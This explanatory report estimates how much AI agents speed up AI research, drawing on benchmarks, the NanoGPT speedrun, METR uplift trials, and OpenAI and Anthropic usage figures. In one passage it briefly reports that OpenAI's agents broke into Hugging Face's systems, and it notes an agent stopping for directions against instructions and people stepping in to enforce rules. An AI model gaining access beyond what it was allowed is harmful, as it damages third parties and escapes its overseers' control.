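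Success also varied by type of task. In October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the failures occurred on complex inference code.

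Benchmarks barely test the Run phase, which includes monitoring, so they miss a type of work that agents already do well. They test coding thoroughly, yet agents' high scores on small programs did not carry over to inference code. Inference code also matters for research, because reinforcement learning depends on it, and companies can't yet rely on agents to write it unaided.

The gap between 79% and 25% also makes the overall trend harder to interpret. If researchers divided their requests equally between these two types, agents would succeed on 52%. With four monitoring requests for every request for inference code, the same agents would succeed on 68%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed during the year, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement. A company benefits either way, but a forecaster shouldn't attribute the whole rise to better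 models.

Other evidence from real work shows that benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's staff study AI rather than train frontier models, so Hong's result is only indirect evidence about AI companies.

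### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is much closer to real training research than most benchmarks are, and its whole history is public. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model with 124 million parameters until its prediction error on unseen web text falls to a fixed level. They can change the architecture, the software and almost anything else about the training.

| Date | Record |
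|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun. The first 20 cut the training time by an average of about 13% each, and the next 57 by about 1.3%. Early contestants could use techniques that other researchers had already developed. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the code already contained many such techniques by July 2025, and many of the next improvements had not appeared anywhere else. About a third of the last 57 records came from ideas invented for the contest.

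Smaller gains per record don't necessarily mean that returns kept falling. Since January 2025, the average percentage gain per record has been steady, and the effort behind each record seems to have changed little. Two of the most prolific contributors estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours. Together, those records cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours of work per 1%. The two contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Experience made them faster, but good ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

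If each 1% cut in training time always took the same number of hours, φ would be 1, meaning that past discoveries had not made new ones harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's averages imply a far less favourable φ of about zero. But the period in which the hours per 1% cut held steady covers little more than one halving of the training time. The hours also come from memory and leave out the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contestants used.

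The contest also measures returns to labour where compute is plentiful. The same two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. A frontier company could see much lower returns to extra labour if its researchers are waiting for chips.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. One system discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed. The four improvements were fairly modest, but so were most recent human ones. Nobody has published how many failed attempts the systems made or how much help they had.

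Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much better documented attempt. The company entered two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a separate track that counts training steps instead of minutes. The model and data are fixed, and contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings. Over two weeks, the agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

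The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. When Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas, neither could improve on the baseline. They also made mistakes of judgement, such as testing a new optimiser without first adjusting the basic settings, so they may have rejected some good ideas. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules, restart an agent or move it on from a single method. Opus repeatedly stopped to ask for directions despite instructions to continue.

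Both agents also needed new human records to keep improving. Opus found one of its most important methods in another contestant's public work, and only after staff had restarted the agent. The agents' labour therefore complemented human labour in this experiment. Ten times as many agents would have searched the known combinations faster, but without new ideas from people they would probably have run out of useful combinations. Newer models may depend less on people. Prime Intellect regards its loosely run experiment as a lower bound on what agents could do.

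### Whether small-scale gains carry over

The contest's most influential product is Muon, an optimiser that helped set the third record. An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text. Many of these parameters are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. Muon adjusts the proposed change to each matrix so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction, which prevents a few directions from dominating. Muon was tested in runs of a few minutes, but Moonshot AI and Z.ai later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the contest's models.

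Other improvements have at least carried over to another small project. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), used many of them in nanochat, his program for training language models. For about $73, nanochat can now train a model that exceeds GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost roughly $43,000. The contestants were aiming for a particular prediction error, so higher scores on different tests suggest that they did more than tune their models to that target. But the comparison is with a model from 2019, so we can't tell from this result whether the same changes would help a frontier model.

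*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that the speedrun doesn't capture effects that depend on scale and suffers from benchmark hacking. A record run of 1 minute 26 seconds on eight chips takes 0.19 GPU-hours. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.1 million GPU-hours, roughly six million times as much.

Over such a range, even a weak dependence on scale can reverse a result. Suppose one change has no effect in the speedrun, but its benefit grows with training compute raised to the power 0.1. With six million times the compute, it makes training nearly five times as efficient. Suppose another change makes the speedrun 10% more efficient, but its benefit shrinks with compute raised to the power 0.01. At the larger scale, it makes training about 6% less efficient. A researcher choosing between them by their speedrun results would pick the second.

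Improvements that help mainly at large scale have been very important. They include the transformer and the better balance between model size and training data that developers adopted in 2022. Hugging Face's rule that researchers can safely drop a change that hurts a small model is therefore sometimes wrong. Following it saves compute but risks missing the improvements that matter most at the frontier.

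These two kinds of error bias estimates of returns in opposite directions. Small benchmarks overstate the value of labour spent on tuning, because some of the gains disappear at scale, but they don't measure the value of ideas that only work in large models. The more progress depends on ideas that researchers can recognise only near frontier scale, the stronger the case that compute is the bottleneck.

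Researchers can partly avoid this by testing a change at several sizes and measuring how its benefit varies. In the first example, a run with 100 times the speedrun's compute would still take only 19 GPU-hours and would show an easily detected gain of 58%. In the second, the benefit would fall from 10% to 5%. A researcher who looked only at the larger test would still adopt the change, and one who wanted to extrapolate the decline would need many repeated runs to distinguish it from noise. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve these methods. Labour spent on better extrapolation would then reduce the compute that other research needs.

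## Randomised experiments with researchers and developers

Benchmarks mostly test agents working alone, but people and AI work together on much of the research at AI companies. Measuring how much AI adds to a researcher's work requires comparing work done with AI to work done without it. Everyday records give a misleading comparison because people choose when to use AI. If a developer uses AI for one-hour jobs but not for five-hour jobs, the records will seem to show a fivefold uplift even if AI makes no difference to how long any job takes.

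Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides whether the developer may use AI for each job, both groups will contain a similar mix of long and short jobs. Any difference in average time too large to be chance must then come from AI. Tossing the coin for each person instead of each job also evens out differences in skill and enthusiasm.

### A slowdown in 2025

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In July 2025, METR reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84.

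The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, as METR researcher Kwa (2026) recalls in an analysis of productivity at Anthropic. People's own estimates, which surveys of AI use rely on, can therefore show a speedup when AI actually slowed them down.

The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, because the best models at the time were from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation. The developers also knew their own code well, so they probably had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. The work itself may also have differed slightly with AI. Kwa estimates that, among the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI, the tasks done with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code. The comparison of times understates AI's contribution if the extra lines were useful tests or documentation, but not if they were padding.

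### Why the next trial broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and more developers. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. The table gives the results METR (2026) published in February, with the time changes also converted into uplift.

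| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

For the returning developers, the point estimate changed from a slowdown with AI to a speedup, but both of the later intervals include no effect. The trial also had problems that a larger sample would not have fixed.

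The worst problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the trial required them to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

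Measured uplift can fall considerably when developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. If a developer spends half the week on tasks where AI saves 10% of the time and half on tasks where it saves 80%, AI saves 45% overall, an uplift of 1.8. If the developer withholds half of the second kind from the trial, the measured uplift is 1.5, and if the developer withholds all of them, it is 1.1. The coin toss still works for the remaining tasks, but AI helps less with them on average. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound, although it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been missing.

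Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. This is worse than withholding tasks beforehand, because the completed tasks are no longer randomly split between the two conditions. If developers give up on the longest tasks only when they have to work without AI, the average time without AI will be too low and the study will underestimate the benefit of AI.

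METR had meanwhile cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the lower pay contributed. Since both changed between the trials, nobody can tell how much each mattered. The refusals are not good evidence of a large uplift, because a tool can make work more pleasant without making it faster, and the developers in the first trial liked AI even while it was slowing them down.

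Even the time spent on a task became hard to record. A developer might spend five minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something else for 50 minutes, then spend five minutes checking the result. For a task that would have taken an hour by hand, the uplift is 1 if the developer logs the whole hour and 6 if they log only the ten minutes they spent on the task. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

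METR considered several new designs. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the results would be noisier. METR could also give everyone the same task, so participants couldn't choose what to submit.

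### The fixed-task pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant the same task. They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, which also avoided the refusals because nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and speeding it up is the kind of infrastructure work that saves computing power at AI companies.

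People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR released this result as an unpolished note, with less review than its research posts get, and it is best treated as a demonstration of the method.

The calculation resembles TasteVal's efficiency figure but uses active hours instead of GPU-hours. It depends on when the stronger group reached the weaker group's final result. The invented runtimes below, for a script that initially takes 60 minutes to run, would give the same speed-up as the pilot.

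| Active hours | Runtime with Opus 4.6 | Runtime with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 40 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 4 | 31 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 27 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 24 minutes | 18 minutes |

The Opus group finishes at 24 minutes. The Fable group falls from 25 minutes at the fourth hour to 20 at the sixth, so by linear interpolation it reaches 24 minutes after 4.4 hours.

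With the same data, a four-hour experiment would have given a speed-up of only 1.4, because the Fable group takes 2.8 hours to reach the 31-minute runtime that the Opus group reaches in four. The method is also sensitive to small errors where the curves are flat. If chance had left the Opus group at 22 minutes instead of 24, the speed-up would be 1.5, and at 26 minutes it would be 2.1. An error of about 8% in the runtime changes the speed-up by about 15%. This sensitivity increases as a script approaches the hardware's limit.

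A speed-up in hours also differs from a gain in output. In this example, the Fable group reaches a particular improvement in 55% of the other group's time, but after eight hours its script is 24/18, or 1.33, times as fast as the other group's. The first measure applies to a company that wants a particular improvement, and the second to one that gives its staff a fixed number of hours.

Runtime has a meaningful zero, so the curve also gives an elasticity. As the Fable group's time increased by 82%, from 4.4 to 8 hours, the speed of its script rose by 33%, which gives an elasticity of ln(1.33)/ln(1.82), or 0.48. This is the output elasticity of labour on this one task only if the extra hours came with no extra research compute.

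Active human time raises a similar problem because it leaves out how long the agents work. It is a sensible way to count hours when people leave agents running, and it avoids the dispute over whether a task took an hour or ten minutes. But a participant who gives an agent good instructions and comes back three hours later may have used a lot of agentic labour and many GPU-hours while recording almost no active time. The 1.8 figure therefore measures the saving in human attention, and the saving in calendar time could be larger or smaller.

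Such experiments need many participants because people work at different speeds. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's time horizons, people's times on the same task typically differed by a factor of 2.3. If that is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, an experiment that put ten people in each group and found a speed-up of 1.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.7. Getting within 25% of the true value would take about 107 people per group, or more than 1,700 hours of work. The 2025 trial largely avoided this problem by having each developer work both with and without AI, which cancels out differences in skill. Similarly, an experimenter here could give each person two tasks, one with each model.

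### Why 1.8 is not the uplift from AI

Both groups in the pilot had access to AI, so the result compares two kinds of human-AI labour. The uplift over unaided work depends on how long people without AI would take to match the Opus group's final result.

| Time without AI | Uplift from Opus 4.6 | Uplift from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 12 hours | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 40 hours | 5 | 9.1 |

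The ratio between the last two columns is 1.8 in every row. We can't use the 2025 trial to determine which row is right, because the developers in it did different tasks and used older models.

The comparison doesn't show what the people contributed either. An agent might do nearly as well alone, in which case most of the difference would come from the models. Or the participants' judgement might be essential, and Fable 5 might make better use of it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require giving the same task and compute to agents without people.

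Comparisons between models are more useful for tracking change. If METR tested each new model against the last, it could multiply the ratios to see how fast uplift was growing, and no participant would have to work without AI. The errors would multiply too, so four comparisons that were each 10% too high would make the total 46% too high. METR would also have to replace tasks as they became too easy, so the ratios would come from different kinds of work.

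The 1.8 figure also applies to only one kind of work, which suits AI well because a participant can time the script and see at once whether a change helped. If such work filled a quarter of a researcher's week and Fable 5 were no better than Opus 4.6 at the rest, switching to Fable 5 would make the week's work only 1.12 times as fast.

The effect on a company's progress would be smaller still. Kwa converts researcher uplift into an overall research speed-up using Greenblatt's weights, raising the uplift to the power 0.55 when compute stays the same. Even if the 1.8 uplift applied to everything researchers do, progress would be only 1.38 times as fast. With the more realistic uplift of 1.12, it would be 1.06 times as fast.

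### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Giving everyone the same task removes the problem of task choice, but researchers choose their own tasks in real work, and AI changes those choices. If coding takes less effort, they write more code. In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures.

Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work someone did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they now do would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth once they have rearranged their time.

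In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, so they now write four documents and eight code changes.

With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5. To calculate uplift in value, METR assumes a day's work is worth the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. This value rises from √16, or 4, to √32, or about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

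In a second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer again divides the day equally, so they go from 0.8 code changes a day to 4.

| Measure | Code twice as fast | Code five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The more AI helps with one activity relative to the others, the more the measures differ. This is a reason to expect the choice of measure to matter more as coding agents improve.

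Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the three always come in this order under certain conditions. Let x₀ and x₁ be the amounts of each task that a person does before and after getting AI, and t₀ and t₁ the hours that each takes. Adding up over all tasks:

uplift on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁

The proof assumes that doing twice as much of every task produces twice as much value. If uplift on old tasks is 1.33, a person with AI could do 1.33 times as much of everything they did before and get 1.33 times the value. They will change their mix of tasks only if that produces more value, so uplift in value is at least 1.33. If uplift on new tasks is 1.5, the person could have done two-thirds as much of the new mix of tasks without AI, for two-thirds of the value. They chose the old mix instead, so the old mix must have been worth at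 least that much, and uplift in value is at most 1.5.

The argument holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose whatever produces the most value. The developers in the first trial were wrong about even the direction of the effect. People may also use AI because it is fun, or accept slow results for a while to learn how to use it. METR warns that such behaviour could reverse the order. I still expect the distinction to roughly hold for experienced users, but it cannot provide strict bounds.

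The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Kwa gives the example of a tool that METR staff built to display how the tasks in a project depend on each other. If such a tool would take 40 hours by hand and takes one hour with an agent, uplift on that task is 40. But the tool was worth less than 40 hours of other work, since nobody built it by hand, and presumably at least one hour, since someone built it once it took that long. A researcher who reports a fortyfold gain may therefore have gained very little.

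A speed-up measured on some tasks may not hold for others in the same category of work. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. But the 80% comes from particular requests, such as writing a memo from material the user supplies, and people probably bring Claude the memos it can help with most. Similarly, a 1.8-fold speed-up on one fine-tuning script may not hold for the rest of a company's infrastructure work.

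The second METR trial does not fit neatly into any of the three measures. Developers told METR that they attempted different types of task when they had agents, which points towards new tasks, but they withheld from the trial many of the tasks where agents would have helped most.

### Timing people with AI on tasks that others did without it

One way around the refusals is to reuse old measurements. METR already has human times for many of its time-horizon tasks, so an experimenter could give the same tasks to people with current AI tools and divide the old times by the new ones. Fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost $7,500 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, or $22,500 with three people per task.

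Task times recorded before AI tools were common are also useful because people who have relied on AI for a year or two may have become slower without it. If a task took six hours before AI tools were common, takes nine hours by hand now and takes three with AI, the uplift is 2 on the old baseline and 3 on the new one. Forecasters need the old baseline to measure how much faster research has become since people worked unaided, while a company needs the new one to estimate what it would lose by switching its agents off.

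This method gives up random assignment. The two groups would be different people, recruited in different years and perhaps for different pay, so a difference in skill would look like an effect of AI. Recruiting people with similar experience could reduce this error but not rule it out. METR's recorded times are also probably too short because they leave out failed attempts, which would make the uplift look too small.

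Other errors have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. A model may have seen solutions to an old task during training, and developers train models heavily on short, checkable problems like those METR used. Even without these errors, the result would be an uplift on old tasks, which is at best a lower bound on uplift in value, and only if the tasks resemble what researchers used to spend their time on.

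The method also becomes less useful as agents improve. Current agents can do many of the older tasks alone, so a person working with AI spends most of their time writing a request and checking the answer. An eight-hour task that needs ten minutes of a person's attention would show a 48-fold uplift, even though the person did almost no research. Longer tasks would leave people more to do, but few have reliable completion times for people working without AI, and engineers willing to do them that way are now hard to find.

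## Company records of agent use, code and experiments

Company records don't require anyone to work without AI, so they avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. But they have no comparison group, so a company can count its agents' hours and its staff's code precisely and still not know what the staff would have achieved without AI. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) distinguishes AI's contribution to research inputs from the resulting progress in capabilities, which is visible only once a company has built the next model. Most of what companies publish about their own agents concerns inputs.

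### OpenAI's agent-workdays

In September and November 2026, OpenAI released figures on its researchers' use of agents. It values this use at API prices, which outside developers pay for the same models.

| Measure | September report (mid-August) | November report (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median daily use per researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
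| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The August figures come from OpenAI, and the October figures come from The Rundown AI and EconoTimes. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Before June, its agents' total runtime was still less than its researchers' total working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of runtime for every eight hours a person works. The total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents launch. Several agents usually run at once, and by the November report, more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four.

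Runtime is a poor measure of output. An agent adds one agent-workday whether it spends eight hours repairing a broken data pipeline or repeating an approach that doesn't work. Runtime also depends on hardware. If OpenAI moved the same agents to chips that ran them twice as fast, they could do the same work in half as many agent-workdays.

Spending can overstate the growth in agent labour. Between August and October, runtime per researcher rose by a factor of 1.8, but median spending quadrupled and spending at the 90th percentile more than tripled. An hour of agent time therefore became about twice as expensive at list prices. According to OpenAI, as reported by EconoTimes, spending can rise because researchers do more, because they switch to more expensive models, or because models and the software around them behave differently. A forecaster who treats the whole increase as extra agent labour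 assumes that the more expensive hours are proportionally more productive.

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the growth rate from OpenAI's spending figures. From September to October, use at the 90th percentile rose by 105%, in line with that estimate, but median use rose by only 62%, so the gap between heavy and typical users widened.

Heavy users raise the average cost of agents above the median, which affects how agents compare with labour costs. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 per workday, the median researcher's agents cost 60% as much as the researcher. But if daily use is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the two October figures imply an average of about $11,000, almost three times the cost of the researcher. The same calculation for August gives an average of about $3,800. At list prices,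 OpenAI's research organisation may therefore have spent about as much on agents as on people in August and far more in October, although most researchers' agents still cost less than the researchers themselves.

Agent use has also grown outside research. OpenAI reports that the median researcher produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while use rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had largely replaced ordinary ChatGPT inside the company. An agent reads files, runs commands and checks its own work, so it may produce many times as many tokens as a chatbot that answers one question. These increases therefore do not show that research or legal work grew by the same factors.

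### Experiments and researchers' time

Experiment counts are a closer measure of research output than token counts. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with growing use of Codex, but OpenAI cautions that its compute also grew substantially. If compute per experimenter doubles and experiments stay the same size, each person can run twice as many even if agents contribute nothing.

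A count of experiments also gives a one-hour test the same weight as a run that takes a thousand chips for a week. In August, the record month, OpenAI was restricting work on its most capable models for security reasons, and researchers moved some computing to other models. The record could reflect faster research or many more small experiments of little value. To distinguish between these, OpenAI would have to publish the computing used per experiment and the share of experiments that led to a change in a model.

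Some less formal evidence shows agents replacing human technical support for researchers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could improve other systems. Posts to one of the main technical-support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. When a researcher gets an answer from an agent in minutes, it saves waiting time and a colleague's attention, but counts of code or experiments don't include either saving.

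In its November report, OpenAI also estimates where its researchers direct their effort, by classifying their contributions and adding them up in workweeks. Contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, transfers from other teams, and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Part of the growth in OpenAI's research labour therefore went into work that may not make models more capable. If it does not, dividing capability gains by total labour would understate the returns.

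The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. These are impressions of a few ideas, and people may remember their own contributions better than an agent's. Still, they suggest that agents had begun to do more in research than carry out instructions.

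### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, according to Fortune (2026). Kwa has tried to infer researcher uplift from these figures.

The calculation treats a researcher's output as a combination of code, C, and everything else, O, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

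Y = C^β · O^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If AI helps only with code, O stays the same while C rises eightfold. Output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. This σ is different from the one between labour and compute, because it describes how easily one part of a researcher's job replaces another. For other values of σ, Kwa uses two equations, in which U is the uplift, g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and M is the increase in code, here 8:

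U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because code output depends on both how fast people code and how much time they choose to spend on it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who code faster move their time elsewhere, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases because extra code adds little value in the first, where the speed-up is large, and a lot in the second, where it is small.

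This is partly a numerical coincidence. Near σ = 1, σ has no effect on the uplift when M, code output as a multiple of its old level, equals e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code output rose 20-fold, the uplift would be 3.4 with σ = 0.5 and 6.0 with σ = 2. Anthropic's code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter, so the uplift may already be starting to depend more on σ.

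The estimated uplift is much more sensitive to β. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the uplift at σ = 1 is 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

Kwa also infers from the table that σ is probably at least 0.5, because low values imply implausible figures, such as coding having become 114 times as fast or Anthropic's researchers spending only 3.5% of their time on it. But this inference works only if researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write code because it is easy and fun, code output could have risen eightfold even though other work was the bottleneck.

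### Wordy code, useless code and wasted time

The eightfold growth in lines of code may overstate the growth in useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, tasks done with AI added more lines than tasks done without it, and Kwa's rough central estimate of the ratio is 1.83. Dividing by this ratio reduces the growth in code from 8-fold to 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity can explain much more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models do not seem much wordier than those of late 2025. However, Kwa concedes that code may become bloated if researchers produce it too quickly to read it.

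AI may also help less with high-stakes code. Kwa assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If each type took half of coding time before AI, low-stakes coding is now 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. The overall uplift is then about 2.5.

Some of the new code comes from Cadillac tasks and has little value. Kwa estimates that AI makes most people less than 25 times as fast at writing such code, so code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 4% as much as an hour of ordinary coding. This minimum is very low, and it too assumes that people choose their tasks sensibly.

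Researchers who divide their time poorly can lower the uplift from AI even while producing more code. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and researchers raise their coding time from 50% to 80% of the week. They produce eight times as much code but only 40% as much of everything else. With σ = 1, output rises by a factor of √(8 × 0.4), or 1.8. If they had kept coding for 50% of the week, they would have produced only five times as much code, but output would have risen by a factor of 2.2.

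The eightfold rise is in total code divided by the number of contributors, so it can also mislead if a few contributors account for much of the increase. Suppose a tenth of contributors write 50 times as much code as before and the rest write 3.3 times as much. The average rise is still eightfold, but the average uplift is 2.35 instead of 2.83, because the heaviest users' extra code has diminishing value. OpenAI's spending figures make a skewed distribution like this quite likely.

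| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 8 | 2.8 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 8 lines for 1, of lower average value | 2.3–2.7 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| AI code is wordier and AI helps less with high-stakes code | 4.4 lines for 1, of lower average value | 1.8–2.1 |
| Nate Rush's suggestion | about 2.5 | 1.6 |

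Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, finds an individual uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase may be closer to 2.5 than 8. Rush also gives more weight to doubts about whose code Anthropic is counting. If much of the growth is in products for customers, for example, it is weak evidence about research.

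Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. AI probably helps with more than code, and correcting for that would raise the basic estimate from 2.83 to 3.2 if AI made other work even 1.3 times as fast. But most of the other corrections lower the figure, they can compound, and nobody has published measurements of them at Anthropic. The code count is compatible with an uplift from about 1.5 to 3. Even an uplift of 2.83 would be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace, because on Greenblatt's weights that uplift would speed up progress only 1.77-fold without more compute.

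Epoch AI measured contributions to OpenAI's public Codex code by effort rather than lines of code. It had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change made by 41 core contributors. By these estimates, 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates measure what METR calls uplift on new tasks. The models make mistakes, and even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler.

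### What staff say

Surveys are an easier alternative to this inference. A METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, found a median self-reported increase in the value of their work of between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a median of 4 times in March, but for output rather than value. Someone who produces four times as much, including many things that were not worth making before, could truthfully give both answers. The respondents also differ, since Anthropic's staff had early access to its best models and more practice with them.

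METR gave reasons to doubt the size of its own result, and the developers in its 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI was partly to blame, which is much less of a problem at Anthropic now. But experience may make people faster without making them better at judging their own speedup.

An earlier Anthropic survey asked staff about Claude Opus 4.6, and the company used the results in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. In a survey of 20 people, one such mistake changes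 a result by five percentage points.

METR's more fundamental objection was that the argument focused on full automation. Staff can truthfully say that a model couldn't replace them even if it makes them twice as fast, and such a speedup could already accelerate AI development substantially. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended larger samples, finer answer scales and different framing.

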